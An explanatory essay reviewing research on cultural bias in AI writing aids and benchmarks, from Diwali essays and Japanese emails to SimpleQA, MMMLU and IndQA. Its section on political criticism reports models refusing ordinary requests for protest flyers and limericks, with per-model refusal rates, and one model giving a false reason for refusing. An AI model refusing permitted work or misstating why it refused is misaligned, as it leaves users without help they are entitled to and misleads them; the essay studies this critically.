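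The essays about Diwali show how cultural detail can be lost. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. An assisted essay also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but did not mention the goddess and ended with "happiness and warmth". Different people wrote the two essays, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (5 of 36 against 3 of 24).

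Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. With suggestions, Indians spent 35% less time on a task and Americans spent 30% less, and the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted this experiment for 149 people in India and the United States. The Indian participants again relied more on the AI than the Americans did. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the finished essays by an average of 20%. The chart could have had this effect even if it was inaccurate. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral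 on the values shown, so perhaps the chart just made people warier.

### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

Many products now write whole emails. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers, who each wrote three emails in their own language to an imaginary boss. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and full of apologies and polite hedges for the other.

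The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. The table shows how much each group's count changed from this baseline.

| | With the direct draft | With the deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts change people's style most when they clash with the writer's culture. That is correct, but it follows almost automatically from how little people edited. Suppose a writer normally uses $b$ markers per 100 words, the draft has $d$, and a share $r$ of the final email comes from the draft. If the writer adds the rest in their usual style, the shift is

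$$r d + (1-r)b - b = r(d-b).$$

With $r = 0.9$, a draft four markers away from the writer's habit moves the email by 3.6 markers, and a draft 0.3 away moves it by 0.27. In the experiment, $r$ averaged between 0.87 and 0.95. Surprisingly, the Japanese participants kept nearly as much of the direct draft (0.87) as of the deferential one (0.90). The direct draft could have offended a real boss, but no participant had to send the email.

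The shifts are probably larger than most users would experience, because the researchers chose the scenarios and drafts with the greatest contrast. The direct draft asking for leave came from an English prompt, and the Japanese participants read it in translation. When the researchers prompted the same models in Japanese, the drafts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.75 in English. A Japanese worker who asks in Japanese would therefore tend to get a draft closer to the local style. The analysis also leaves out the 36% of American participants and 3% of Japanese participants who didn't ask for both drafts.

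The Americans' results matter for the idea of Westernisation because people moved towards whatever style the draft had. Whether AI makes the world's emails more American therefore depends on the default style of the products' drafts.

Other evidence suggests that writing is becoming more uniform, but doesn't show that it is becoming more Western. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links ChatGPT's launch to a sharp drop in how much online writing varies in complexity. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research papers now carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened those traces further, though the paper calls this an upper bound, since few researchers have a model rewrite everything.

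There seem to be no comparable experiments with writers in Africa, the Middle East or Latin America. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) describes the nearest African evidence, a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria by the design firm YUX. Of the 385 people whose answers could be classified, 51.9% reported a cultural or linguistic problem. This category includes products misrecognising a Nigerian accent as well as products assuming Western social norms, so the figure doesn't measure cultural bias alone. It also doesn't show whether the respondents' own writing has changed.

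### Requests for political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports how ten models from six companies responded in March 2026 to requests to help users criticise the people who govern them. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds it through a trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's.

The researchers asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, in each of ten places, and repeated each request five times. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them. The refusal rate was 14% for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce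 them.

It would be easy to summarise this as a willingness to mock Western leaders but not others. However, the second group includes two places in East Asia and one in Latin America, and the gap varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
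| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the size of the overall effect is uncertain because each group had only five places (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27.1).

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because speech there is free but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Political sensitivity may therefore matter as well as law. The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have some labels swapped. It lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of requests, but according to the text this model refused none. Swapping the Google and DeepSeek rows makes the figures match the text, which would mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 was the model that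 refused 25%.

The models' stated reasons for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to criticise Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, replying that it could not make a protest flyer about any specific political leader. It then made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

A model that refuses a request doesn't necessarily favour the government in question. When the researchers asked for opinions, the models that answered were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against those governments, but 57% of the explanations for those answers mentioned risk. A model that warns a Thai user about prison may be giving sensible advice. However, the researchers sent their requests from Australia, and the same caution is less helpful to someone planning a legal protest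 in Brisbane.

They asked only in English, so the differences between Chinese and English answers described earlier don't affect these results. They also used the companies' APIs with the cloud providers' content filters turned off, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

Like the earlier findings on answers about China, these results concern political speech about governments, not intellectual traditions. Refusing to criticise Xi Jinping isn't especially Confucian, since Confucian writers praised ministers who remonstrated with their rulers. To test that tradition, a researcher could ask a model how a Confucian official should object to an unjust order.

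### SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena

Developers and buyers also compare models using general measures not designed to test culture. One is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with "a single, indisputable answer". Another is Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited every SimpleQA question and 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection connected with the Arena. Their rubric scores six problems from 0 to 2, where 2 is the worst. The problems are assuming a Western frame of reference, relying on English-language sources, demanding a single answer, crediting individuals for a group's work, omitting the Global South or viewing it through a colonial lens, and asking something people couldn't answer from oral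 or community knowledge.

Zahra and colleagues' clearest finding doesn't depend on the rubric. SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, but 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. They trace those 117 questions to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South accounts for 5.4% of the benchmark. Counting the countries covered would not reveal this concentration. It also would not show that the official founding date of a town such as Sonsón marks when it became a municipality and leaves out who lived there before.

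The rubric scores are much less convincing. SimpleQA averaged only 1.78 out of a possible 12, and 1.00 of that came from the part about English-language sources. Every question scored 1 on this part, which the rubric defines as having mainly English sources but some alternatives. Yet Zahra and colleagues write that every question requires English-language archives, which by their own definitions would score 2. A Spanish record would be enough to answer a question about the founding of a Colombian town, for example. All 600 chatbot conversations also scored 1 on this part, although nearly a quarter of them were not in English.

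The part of the rubric about the Global South has a similar problem. A question that leaves the Global South out should score 2. More than 90% of the questions don't mention it, but none scored 2. Two people also scored a sample of 52 questions by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was −0.40 on the Global South and −0.24 on individualism, even after they discussed their differences. These two parts of the rubric need rewriting before anyone relies on them.

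To show that a benchmark could do better, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions, community knowledge and non-Western mathematics. This counter-benchmark averaged 0.64, compared with SimpleQA's 1.78, a difference they describe as large, at about one standard deviation. But 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap comes from the part of the score for English-language sources, on which all 50 new questions scored 0. The other five parts together averaged 0.78 for SimpleQA and 0.64 for the counter-benchmark, which is nearly the same.

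A rubric written by a benchmark's critics can make their objections precise and let others check them, but it can't settle whether the objections are right, especially when the critics also write the questions that do well on it. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that their questions need comparison with an independent set. In a better test, one group would write the questions and another would score them without knowing which benchmark they came from. Researchers should then give both sets to the same models, because no model has answered the 50 questions and we don't know whether they would change any ranking.

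Some of what the rubric penalises is also hard to avoid in any exam. IslamicTurathBench, the exam on classical Islamic scholarship, asks for definite answers from written books, so it would lose marks for demanding a single answer and for excluding oral knowledge, even though neither makes it Western. A more useful criticism of SimpleQA is about how people interpret its scores. OpenAI's researchers chose the questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so the questions are not a representative sample of facts, and a high score shows little about a model's knowledge of Akan proverbs.

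The Arena figures raise the separate issue of whose preferences count. English accounted for 76.3% of the sampled conversations, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of conversations, while Chinese speakers make up an estimated 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once in 600 conversations. Zahra and colleagues attribute the user estimates to the International Telecommunication Union, but their reference list includes only Internet World Stats.

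A better estimate is unlikely to eliminate such a large gap. But the gap is in the languages people used, and we can't infer from it where they came from or what they believe. A Nigerian lawyer and an Indian student may both write to a chatbot in English. The data is also from 2023, so current voters could be quite different. Still, a model that was excellent in Hindi and mediocre in English would have had little chance of winning votes from this group.

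### Translated exams

MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from algebra to American history. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. Professional translators produced OpenAI's version, MMMLU, in 14 languages. OpenAI described it in the system card (the safety and testing report) for its o1 model.

Even a perfect translation of a benchmark, into Yoruba for example, keeps the subjects of the original questions. One MMLU question asks which of four statements about voting in the United States is inaccurate, and one of the statements concerns people with a GED, an American alternative to a high-school diploma.

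Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions for *Global MMLU* and found that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the geographic references, and 86.5% of the cultural references were Western, mostly American. More than 80% of the philosophy questions depended on such knowledge, compared with only 30 of 950 questions in science, technology and mathematics.

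This affects which model looks best. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on the culturally sensitive questions alone, the order changed by an average of 7.3 positions per language, compared with 3.7 on the remaining questions. These are presumably totals for the whole list of models. If each model had moved 7.3 places, the change would have been greater than shuffling the list at random, which moves each of $n$ models by an average of

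$$\frac{n^2-1}{3n} = \frac{14^2-1}{3 \times 14} \approx 4.6$$

places.

Singh and colleagues' own version covers 42 languages and labels a subset of questions as culturally sensitive or not, so researchers can score the two groups separately. That makes comparisons between languages fairer, because a model tested in Arabic needn't lose marks for not knowing American law. But this version adds no questions about Arab law, and dropping the sensitive questions would leave mostly science, medicine and business.

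### OpenAI's benchmark for India

OpenAI itself now considers MMMLU too easy to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a replacement for India, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts, among them a Kannada linguist, a Tamil poet and a historian of Bengal, write original questions instead of translating American ones. The questions cover ten subjects, including literature, law and ethics, and religion.

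For each question, the experts also listed what a good answer should include or avoid, and gave each item a weight. A model then checks the answer against the list. If $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a question asks how two schools of Vedanta differ on the self. The experts might give 5 points for Shankara's position, 3 for Madhva's and 2 for citing a relevant text. An answer that got both positions right but cited no text would score 0.8. Using an LLM judge to apply these criteria is better than asking it for a general impression, because people who know the subject have decided what earns points.

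OpenAI kept only IndQA questions that most of its own strongest models had answered badly. According to the news site Parameter, even GPT-5 scored below 40%, but this selection makes low scores likely. OpenAI warns that the selection could put its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models. The selection could also exaggerate progress. Some questions will have passed the filter because the older models happened to answer them badly, and a new model of the same ability would do better on those. Since OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a family of models, adding questions chosen without testing them on any model would help.

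IndQA comes closer to testing traditions than SimpleQA or MMMLU does, but its coverage of India is incomplete. Its 12 languages don't include Urdu, the language of much Indian Muslim scholarship. OpenAI says it wants to create similar benchmarks for other regions, and experts there could write questions on Ubuntu or the philosophy of liberation in the same format.

Like other exams, IndQA doesn't test what a model mentions without being asked. A model could earn full marks for explaining the rituals of Diwali and still suggest Christmas to an Indian user who types "my favourite festival is".
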